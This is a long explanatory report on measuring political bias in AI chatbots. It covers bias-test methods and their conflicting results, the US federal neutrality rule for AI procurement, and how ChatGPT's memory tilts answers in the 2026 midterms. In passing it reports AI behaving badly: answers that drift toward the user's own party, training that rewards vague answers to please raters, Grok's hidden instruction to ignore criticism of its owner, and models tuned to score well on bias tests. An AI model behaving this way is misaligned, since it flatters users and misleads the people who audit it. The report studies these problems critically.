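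SpaceXAI already trains a model this way. Its note writer includes a version of Grok trained on what raters previously found helpful, and a second customized model predicts whether raters will accept each draft. Another program withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it can remove an accurate note because its first few readers disliked it. Miller and colleagues report how often raters accepted the notes but not how often the notes were correct.

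A note writer can skip a divisive post, and the quota system rewards it for doing so, but a chatbot has to reply. Suppose a user asks whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics rigged its figures in 2025. An accurate answer, that nobody has produced evidence of rigging, might average 0.9 from raters on the left and 0.3 from raters on the right. A vague answer, that people disagree about the figures, might average 0.65 from both. With the baseline from the earlier example, the accurate answer scores 0.43 and the vague one 0.48. Both would pass X's threshold, but training rewards whichever scores higher, so over many such questions the model would learn to be vague.

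A safer method would be to check answers for accuracy first and use the ratings only to choose between accurate ones. The ratings can help in judging wording and sources. Notes linking to a highly biased website are about 7% less likely to seem helpful than those linking to a less biased one, according to *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025). Even then, a company would have to make sure the model didn't drop official statistics just because some raters distrust the agencies that produce them.

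Using ratings to check a finished chatbot would be less risky. A company could publish how people with different viewpoints rate its answers on each topic, then re-examine the evidence wherever one side's ratings are low. If an answer turned out to be right, the company could try to explain it better but would not change the conclusion.

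## Tests of political slant in chatbots

Testing a chatbot for political slant is harder than rating a single note on Community Notes, because a chatbot can answer any question and can treat two users differently. Researchers, companies and journalists mostly use five methods: political questionnaires, readers' ratings, pairs of opposing requests, loaded questions, and counts of left and right arguments in short answers. The results conflict so often that a company can honestly cite one test as evidence that its model is neutral while a critic cites another as evidence that it isn't.

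### Political questionnaires

The oldest method gives the model a political quiz like those voters take online. A tester shows it a statement, such as "the rich should pay more tax", and requires an answer on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each answer adds points to an economic or a social score, and the totals place the model on a political map. *Researchers* (2026), from the University of Copenhagen, describes one such study, which used statements from Danish candidate tests, quizzes that match voters with politicians.

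A model's measured political position depends heavily on how the test is given. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight small open models with a popular quiz, the Political Compass Test, in 300 set-ups. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but changing the language, the instructions or the answer format moved the results considerably.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that a model can't give a balanced answer to a quiz that requires it to agree or disagree. The model in that study gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 open prompts, so its quiz choices would reveal little about how it answers ordinary questions.

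Forced-choice tests show how chatbots answer users who insist on a choice. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a study in which researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which it said doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

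Researchers in Sweden tested six models with writing tasks instead of a quiz, asking for opinion pieces, social media posts and other texts on 107 issues. They classified about 148,000 results as for, against or neutral and compared them with the positions of Swedish parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. But the middle differs between countries. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept some form of government healthcare. A model trained on text from all over the world can therefore seem left-wing in Houston even if it seems moderate in London.

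### Readers' ratings of perceived slant

Perceived slant is how far readers judge an answer to favour one political side. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford measured it by asking 24 models 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and judged which way each leaned. The researchers then averaged 180,126 of these judgments into a score for each model.

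Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Readers rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. In a later run in the summer of 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-slanted, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*. They didn't know they were judging Grok, so Elon Musk's reputation can't have influenced their ratings, though it may have influenced readers in the experiment with named fact-checks.

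Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models that Hall compares by party. Both groups rated unslanted answers higher than answers that favoured their own side. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

Readers can't notice a fact that an answer leaves out, and they may mistake an unwelcome truth for slant. Westwood and colleagues mostly avoided that mistake by choosing questions about values, which have no correct answer. Their scores therefore provide little evidence of how a model handles contested facts.

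An answer can also avoid slant by being useless. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead look for the answer that earns the most approval while treating both sides of an issue equally. Suppose one answer about gun control earns approval scores of 0.80 and 0.50 from the two sides, a second earns 0.66 and 0.64, and a third earns 0.40 from each. The third is perfectly equal, but this method would choose the second, which both sides prefer to the third.

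In one study, 7,434 people rated chatbot answers on 20 disputed issues, using questions taken from Reddit. The liberal side approved of ordinary answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than the other side did, while Grok's answers did not lean liberal overall. Answers with one short paragraph for each side did best. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than for answers that simply took the reader's side. A company would apparently give up little by offering balance, at least on questions of value, though the participants were rating answers to other people's questions.

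### Opposing requests

A paired-prompt test makes the same request from two opposing political positions and compares the quality of the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A pair might request two persuasive essays, one for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refused to help.

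| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 had no such instructions, so its gap of five or six points from the Claude models may be partly due to the difference in prompts.

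Newer Claude models have scored about the same. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a point of Sonnet 4.6. The test can still identify a poor model, but most scores are too close to the maximum to be of much use in ranking the good ones.

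The score also doesn't show which side got the worse answers. A model that scores 96% treats about 54 of the 1,350 pairs unevenly, and those could all disadvantage conservatives or be split equally between the parties. Each request is a single short prompt, so the test can't detect slant that develops over a long conversation. Most of the requests come from someone who already has a side or a claim in mind, and the model may answer differently when people don't.

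### Loaded questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of how models respond to loaded language. The test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The prompts on the Mexican border include one about "racist border militarization" and another about the country "being invaded". A grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason.

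OpenAI's older models had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on angry ones, and angry liberal questions had a larger effect than angry conservative ones.

OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including those about recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in a hundred is about politics, up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias, and if only one in a thousand is, up to 10% could. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask about politics.

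The test leaves out web search. This is a serious gap for contested facts, because a chatbot can favour one side through the sources it picks.

### Left and right arguments in short answers

In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models questions from the study by Westwood and colleagues and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the social network Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the other 93%.

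The percentages fit a set of 30 questions, so Claude's and Grok's scores differed by one question. OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to add context.

The LessWrong essay tested these objections by repeating the experiment and removing its restrictions one at a time:

| Set-up | Left-only answers, GPT-5.5 | Left-only answers, Claude Opus 4.8 |
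|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

Some of the effect came from an unexpected place. The Post's instructions included a request not to give "the essay" a title, and this seemed to matter more than the required reading level, perhaps because an essay usually argues for one side. (That comparison was within the margin of error.)

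The last row changes the set of questions, keeping only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This seems to have removed 11 of the 30 questions, including one on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The rule is reasonable, since most Republicans don't favour conquest either, but the questions it removed account for about half of GPT-5.5's remaining one-sided answers.

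Counting arguments also misses how a model weighs them. When newer models checked the answers for any preference, they rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers in the last set-up as favouring the left at least slightly, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The Post exaggerated how one-sided the models are in normal use, but it was right that GPT-5.5 leans left.

### How a model can pass one test and fail another

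Suppose a tester chooses ten policies, including rent control. For each policy, a supporter and an opponent each ask a model for a persuasive essay. The model writes two equally good essays every time, so it scores 100% for even-handedness. A third user with no stated view asks whether the city should adopt rent control and limits the answer to 30 words. The model says yes and gives a reason. If it takes the left-leaning position in such short answers on eight of the ten policies, 80% of its answers are left-only by the Post's method.

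Both results are valid because the tests measure different things. The paired test measures how well a model helps people who tell it what to argue, while the short answers show which argument it picks when nobody tells it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored about 95% on paired prompts, but 43% of its answers in the Post's test were left-only. Conversely, a model would pass the Post's test and fail Anthropic's if it listed both sides for the third user but wrote a good essay for one campaigner and refused the other.

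Sustained pressure gives yet another ranking. Vetto, which publishes evaluations of AI models, had simulated users with various politics push the models to take their side, and a panel of four models judged whether each stayed neutral:

| Model | Left-only short answers (The Post) | Passed under pressure (Vetto) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
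| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |

Gemini falls from first place to last. The newer Claude Fable 5, which the Post did not test, passed 55% of the time.

The most relevant test for someone checking a political claim would be a plain question asked in the ordinary app, with web search on and no word limit. None of the five methods has been used in quite that way. Such a test would still miss slant that depends on a user's history if it were run from a new account. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory tilts answers slightly towards the user's own party.

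### When balance is an error

All of these methods treat a one-sided answer as a possible fault. That suits questions of values, such as the death penalty, but it can punish a correct answer to a factual question. For example, one user might ask for the evidence that tax cuts pay for themselves, which most economists reject, and another for the evidence that they don't. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in the two answers is similarly strong. An honest model would give the first user a much weaker case, so it could score lower than a model that made the weak case look strong.

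Anthropic avoids this mistake in its written guidelines by asking Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. However, the score includes no separate check of accuracy.

Some chatbot answers are balanced when they shouldn't be. Gemini did best in the Post's test partly because it was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory, which was that doing so could strengthen the US economy. Hall recounts that in February 2024 an earlier version of Gemini did not choose when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. Google quickly fixed that answer.

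An accurate model can also appear biased in a test's overall score. Suppose a test has 80 questions about values and 20 about facts, and the evidence supports the left's belief on 14 of the 20 and the right's on 6. A model that presents both sides of every values question and gets every fact right will give 14 left-only answers and 6 right-only ones. It will be scored as leaning left, and it could remove that lean only by getting facts wrong or pretending to doubt them. If the evidence favored the right on most of the factual questions, the same model would appear to lean right.

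This probably explains a small part of the slant that testers have found. The LessWrong essay cites research in which training a grading model purely for truthfulness produced a modest left-leaning tendency. But in the Post's test, GPT-5.5 also endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer healthcare and abolishing the electoral college. Facts can inform these debates but can't settle them, so accuracy is a poor justification for answering as if they could.

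Hall wants companies to test separately whether a model can tell the two kinds of question apart, and to state publicly when the model takes a position and when it stays neutral. Somebody still has to decide which questions the evidence has settled, and the parties often disagree about that too.

### Tests that score truth

A test with an answer key gives no credit for false balance. The research group Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions designed to elicit from chatbots falsehoods popular on the left or the right. Its president describes the results in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance*. The group set its analysis plan in advance, used new accounts to avoid personalized answers, and published every question and response.

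The table shows its results next to those of Forum AI, which asked the same four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives the accuracy scores.

| Chatbot | Correct where the right errs (Just Facts) | Correct where the left errs (Just Facts) | All 100 questions (Just Facts) | Accuracy on news (Forum AI) |
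|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | 81% | 91.1% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | 81% | 75.4% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% | 84% | 58.9% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | 80% | 57.1% |

Claude comes first in one test and third in the other, where it scores more than 30 points below ChatGPT. The Forum AI questions included breaking news, on which all the chatbots did worse, and the two tests may have used different versions of each chatbot. Neither test gives a general accuracy rate that a voter could rely on.

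The article doesn't give the overall Just Facts percentages in the table, but they can be calculated from its other figures. The chatbots made 74 errors in 400 answers, which matches the published rates if 67 questions targeted falsehoods from the left and 33 targeted falsehoods from the right. This uneven split makes the raw counts misleading, though it doesn't distort the rates. Grok made 11 errors on questions about the left's falsehoods and 9 on questions about the right's, but its error rate was higher on the right's. With only 33 questions about the right's falsehoods, a single answer changes a chatbot's error rate on them by about three percentage points. Only ChatGPT's gap between the two sides was statistically significant.

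The choice of questions is also open to political dispute. One question was whether government funding per college student had risen since 2000, after inflation. The answer key lists a 31% rise and classifies the opposite claim by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders as a falsehood from the left, because they counted only state and local money. The key is correct for the question as worded, but the senators' supporters could write a test that covered only state and local funding and score the opposite answer as correct.

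Another question asked what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry on an average day because of poverty. The correct option was less than 1%. The share would be larger for hunger at any time in a year, and a different party's supporters might get that question wrong.

People can also disagree about which evidence should count. Just Facts asked whether more people had died in the vaccine group or the placebo group of the main COVID-19 vaccine trials, and the answer it counted as correct was "about the same". Claude chose the vaccine group, which was wrong. Asked a follow-up question, it added that later real-world evidence had overwhelmingly reversed the finding. Just Facts called this a second falsehood, arguing that evidence from outside randomized trials can mislead. Many epidemiologists would give that evidence much more weight.

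Smaller tests depend even more on who picks the questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, but it used only ten claims, so replacing two or three could change the result considerably. Republicans and Democrats could instead each write half the questions and agree on the answer key before anyone tests a model. They would probably have to drop some of the most contested questions, the ones that most need testing.

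### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both used their own models as graders, which Hall compares to letting students mark their own exams. He argues that a model may not detect a bias it shares, and in his research, models' ratings often differed from those of ordinary Americans. He also thinks the public is unlikely to trust the result.

Anthropic's results partly answer the objection that its grader might favour Claude models. The grader rated Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models, so it wasn't crudely favouring Claude. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Anthropic's grader on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

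Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The actual graders' agreement was therefore a little over halfway from chance to perfect. If the human graders also passed about 90% of pairs, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict, which suggests that people don't share a clear idea of even-handedness.

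GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, when one answer in a pair only said that the issue was complex, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair while Claude failed it. Claude's judgment seems better, because a user who asked for an argument and didn't get one has not received equal help. Still, Llama's score of 66% depends partly on that judgment.

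Publishing the test does more to answer the objection than agreement between graders, which could share blind spots. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a sceptic can rerun everything with a different grader. Other researchers have already used the dataset's categories to write 3,240 new pairs (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026). Stray and colleagues describe the companies' tests as proprietary and opaque. That is unfair to Anthropic but closer to the truth for OpenAI, whose article gives only sample prompts and a simplified version of the grading instructions. Stray and colleagues also note that companies have been tuning their models to do well on such tests since the White House demanded neutral AI from its contractors, so a high score may partly reflect that tuning.

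Who designs the test may matter more than who owns the model that grades it. The Post checked its reporter's labels with an OpenAI model, which agreed 98% of the time even though OpenAI's chatbot had scored worst. In the LessWrong replication, a different OpenAI model matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels. Changing the grader hardly affected the result, but removing the Post's instructions and 11 of its questions cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers from about 80% to 15.8%. A company that chooses the questions, the settings and the definition of bias can make its model look less biased even if every grade is honest.

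Outsiders have limited say in these choices. In April 2026, Anthropic said three organizations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and a free-speech institute at Vanderbilt University, were reviewing how its models handle free expression and political conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, states that the company ran most of that model's evaluations in-house.

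## The US government's neutrality rule for AI it buys

Companies that sell language models to the US government must now meet a federal standard of political neutrality. This gives someone other than the companies a say in what counts as bias. But the officials who apply it answer to a president from one of the two parties.

### What the order requires

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers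 also may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The second principle, neutrality, is partly a disclosure rule because it makes an exception for judgments that users can see. For example, a model sold to the government with Grok's former hidden instruction to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk and Trump would probably break this principle. If the company showed the instruction to every user, the model might comply, though it could still break the truth-seeking principle.

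The order covers only AI that the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market. But if a company trains one model for all its customers, the changes it makes to satisfy the government may also affect what the public sees. Trump seemed to want this wider effect. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him at the signing, urging all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology".

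### What companies have to hand over

The order left the details to the president's budget office. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as memo M-26-04, came out on December 11, three weeks late. Agencies must now ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
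- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency can also request system prompts, details of content filters, and the methods and results of bias tests. It can ask about training done abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. Where practicable, it should avoid demanding model weights, the internal numbers that training produces.

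The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and set up a process for staff to report violations. New contracts for language models must include the requirements. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where they can, and should do so before extending a contract. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply the rule to them too. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the office's director decides otherwise, but the order has no end date.

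Neither document sets a passing score. The memo gives a paired-prompt test as an example of a bias evaluation and lets agencies decide how uneven the answers can be.

### How the Energy Department applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, turned the memo into a contract clause. Vendors must test their systems for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and give the department a summary on request. They must recheck compliance every year and give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality.

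If the department finds a material violation, it can send a written notice and set a deadline for fixing the problem. A vendor that misses the deadline can lose payment for the affected work, and the department can suspend parts of the system or end the contract. It can also record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations, which other agencies may consult when choosing suppliers. The clause doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

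The department also wrote its own definition of neutrality, under which a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This is stricter than the order's ban on intentional partisan judgments, because a model can favour one side without anyone intending it.

Applied literally, the definition also conflicts with truth-seeking. Suppose an employee asks whether human emissions are warming the climate. The accurate answer is yes, which disadvantages the viewpoint that they aren't. The clause doesn't rank the two principles, so a vendor can't tell which should prevail. A sensible contracting officer would accept the accurate answer, but the vendor has to rely on that officer's judgment.

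### A softer clause in October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, spent much of 2026 drafting its own clause. Vendors objected to earlier versions. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes one trade group saying that companies that only run or resell someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

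The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The requirements on neutrality have therefore changed considerably since the order:

| Text | What it requires on neutrality |
|---|---|
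| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and no intentional partisan judgments that users can't see |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same, without the words "such as DEI" |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favouring of any party, ideology or viewpoint by default |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

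The GSA clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which it doesn't define, and for any other factors the government chooses. The June draft allowed the government to suspend a model until the vendor fixed its performance problems, while the final version allows suspension "at any time". The final version also limits what a vendor pays for removing a model to 25% of the value of the affected order.

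Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the new wording with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the shorter clause was harder to use as a political weapon but said an official could still try to coerce a vendor (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

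The Pentagon, by contrast, kept the original language. On October 20, seven months after the deadline for updating policies, it sent its buyers templates for applying both principles, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Its memo calls compliance mandatory.

No agency seems to have publicly ended a contract under the rule by early December 2026. The Pentagon removed Anthropic from its supply chain, but under a different law. A federal appeals court backed the removal, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests the decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. If so, a company pressured to change its model's political answers might not tell the public.

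### The case for the rule

Republicans had some grounds for complaint. Several tests have found that most leading models lean left, and readers from both parties noticed it. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models between 19 and 39 points to the left on a scale from −100 to 100. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly to the right, but its score was not distinguishable from neutral. The order also cites a real and embarrassing error in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers.

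A government is also entitled to set standards for the products it buys. A tax office shouldn't answer the public's questions with a chatbot that lectures half of them about their politics. Asking for system prompts and test results is an unintrusive way to check for this, because a company can still keep its model weights private and choose its own methods. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty would be a good rule for any chatbot, and it resembles a statistical agency's practice of publishing a margin of error with an estimate.

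However, the order is poorly designed to correct the political lean it describes. It bans judgments that developers encode intentionally, but much of the measured lean is probably a by-product of the training text and of how graders rate answers, and a company can truthfully deny having intended it. The Energy Department's definition would cover an unintended lean, but it is also the version that could punish accurate answers.

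### The case against

Critics object most to who decides whether an AI's answers are neutral. For example, a federal employee might ask a chatbot whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics rigged its jobs figures, as Trump claimed. If the chatbot accurately answers that nobody has shown any manipulation, and the employee reports that answer as partisan, officials who work for Trump would assess the complaint. They may well dismiss it, but a Democrat would have little reason to assume they would.

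The order also names particular ideas as bias. Its description of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which would be a fault in any model, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. These concepts combine political claims with questions that researchers can study, such as whether employers treat identical job applications differently based on the applicant's apparent race. A model should be able to report that research, including its weaknesses, without its maker worrying about losing a contract. Conservatives had complained about all three of the order's examples of biased AI. The budget office removed "such as DEI" when it restated the principle, which helps, but its memo still implements the order.

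Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution told Michigan Public (2025) that some people regard basic scientific facts as left-leaning or "woke". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* accuses the White House of pushing companies towards conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality".

Even if nobody enforces the rule, a company that doesn't know how much slant an official will tolerate has a reason to change its answers more than the text requires. Other Republican officials were applying pressure at the same time. The New York Times' *The chat-bot culture wars are here* reports that House Republicans subpoenaed AI developers in March 2025, and that in July Missouri's attorney general began investigating whether four companies had trained their models to give biased answers about Trump.

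### Did the answers move?

The best evidence on change over time comes from *Changing Tunes*, which put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers became more hedged. They generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. A company's efforts to satisfy the order might produce both changes, but new versions differ from old ones in many ways, and the study can't separate the order's influence from other causes.

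Models had also shifted rightward before the order. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* describes earlier research that found this shift in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 3,000 responses per model to a political quiz. Any changes after July 2025 did not remove the lean, which Schaul still found in June 2026. The Decoder concluded from those results that Trump's campaign had so far changed nothing. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a single test can't show where the models would have been without the campaign.

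The question may never get a good answer. Researchers usually can't recover what a chatbot would have told people in the past, so someone has to ask it the same questions regularly and save the replies (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Without saved replies, violations are also hard to judge. If an agency accuses a vendor of bias and the vendor updates its model the next day, outsiders can't check the accusation.

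### What both parties could accept

The safeguards for official statistics mostly restrain the administration in power. Directive 3, for example, makes officials wait before commenting on a jobs report. The neutrality rule instead gives officials the power to inspect a source of facts, test it and penalize its maker. The difference is partly reasonable, since the government is a customer. But if the aim is public trust, as stated in the memo's title, the people judging neutrality shouldn't depend on a politician who benefits from particular answers.

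A standard that both parties support would need a published test, with the threshold fixed before anyone runs it. Suppose a model treats 190 of 200 prompt pairs evenly, and the other ten split seven to three against conservatives. If each uneven pair were equally likely to go either way, seven or more would go against conservatives about one time in six, so this is weak evidence of systematic bias. Under the current rule, an official could still cite the seven as a violation, and an official from the other party could ignore them or cite the three. If Republicans and Democrats had jointly chosen the questions and the threshold, neither official could choose which results to count.

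Someone outside the executive branch would also have to judge disputed cases. Congress's auditor, the GAO, or a new body modelled on Britain's statistics regulator could do this. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A vendor could still contest a termination under ordinary contract law, but a citizen who thinks a vendor has tilted its model right to please the White House can't use the order to sue.

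Congress may also find it harder to check how agencies apply the rule. In November 2026, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers, Trump signed another order that makes the White House a gatekeeper between contractors and Congress. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* that agencies can suspend or bar companies that don't comply. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* that contractors must now choose between a threat to their business and later contempt proceedings.

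The present rule would probably not survive a change of government intact. A Democratic president could revoke the order in a day, or keep it and reinterpret it. The memo forbids answers that favour "ideological dogmas" but names none, so a Democratic budget director could apply the phrase to doubts about climate change or the 2020 election. Republicans who would object to that have the same reason for concern as Democrats do now. A law would last longer than an order, and from January 2027 it would normally need the votes of a Democratic Congress and Trump's signature, so neither party could define neutrality alone.

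## Chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections

Researchers who tested chatbots before the midterm elections of November 2026 found small differences in what the chatbots told Republicans and Democrats. A chatbot can differ in this way and still pass the paired-prompt tests that the federal neutrality rule suggests, because such tests usually run without a user's history. The researchers also found that chatbots cited partisan websites that pose as local news, and that many answers contained plain errors. Official statistics contain errors too, but a statistical agency gives everyone the same figure, chooses its data sources and publishes its corrections.

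### Answers that depend on who asks

The Algorithms+Elections Project ran the most realistic of these tests. Between October 31 and November 3, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent political questions, such as how the tariffs had affected the country, through their own account. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory.

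The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, even to the same person. If two memory-off answers typically differ by 0.5 points, and a memory-on answer differs from a memory-off one by 0.6, only the extra 0.1 is due to memory. The researchers found that memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference between answers, and moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

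This effect is small. The project's figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the average answer moved by about 0.08 points on a scale from −3 to +3. If the shift was equal in both parties and nothing else differed, a Republican who asked the same question as a Democrat would get the more Republican-friendly answer about 56% of the time, instead of 50%.

The same average could also come from a few large shifts, since one answer in 25 moving by two points would produce it. One of the project's examples is far larger than the average. When a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy asked about the Senate race, the memory-off answer scored 0, while the memory-on answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Outright recommendations were very rare, though. The judges found two in 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on.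 (An OpenAI model named the Democrat almost every time in the forced-choice study that Bot Mutiny summarized, but those researchers had told it not to hedge.)

The project calls its results preliminary and says the numbers may change. Its participants were all willing to let researchers send questions from their accounts. The evidence on direction is only moderately strong, because chance would produce a shift this large up to one time in 20 even if memory had no such effect. The comparison also misses anything ChatGPT infers from a user's name or location with memory off. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers running a similar project told the New York Times it was too early for firm conclusions about bias.

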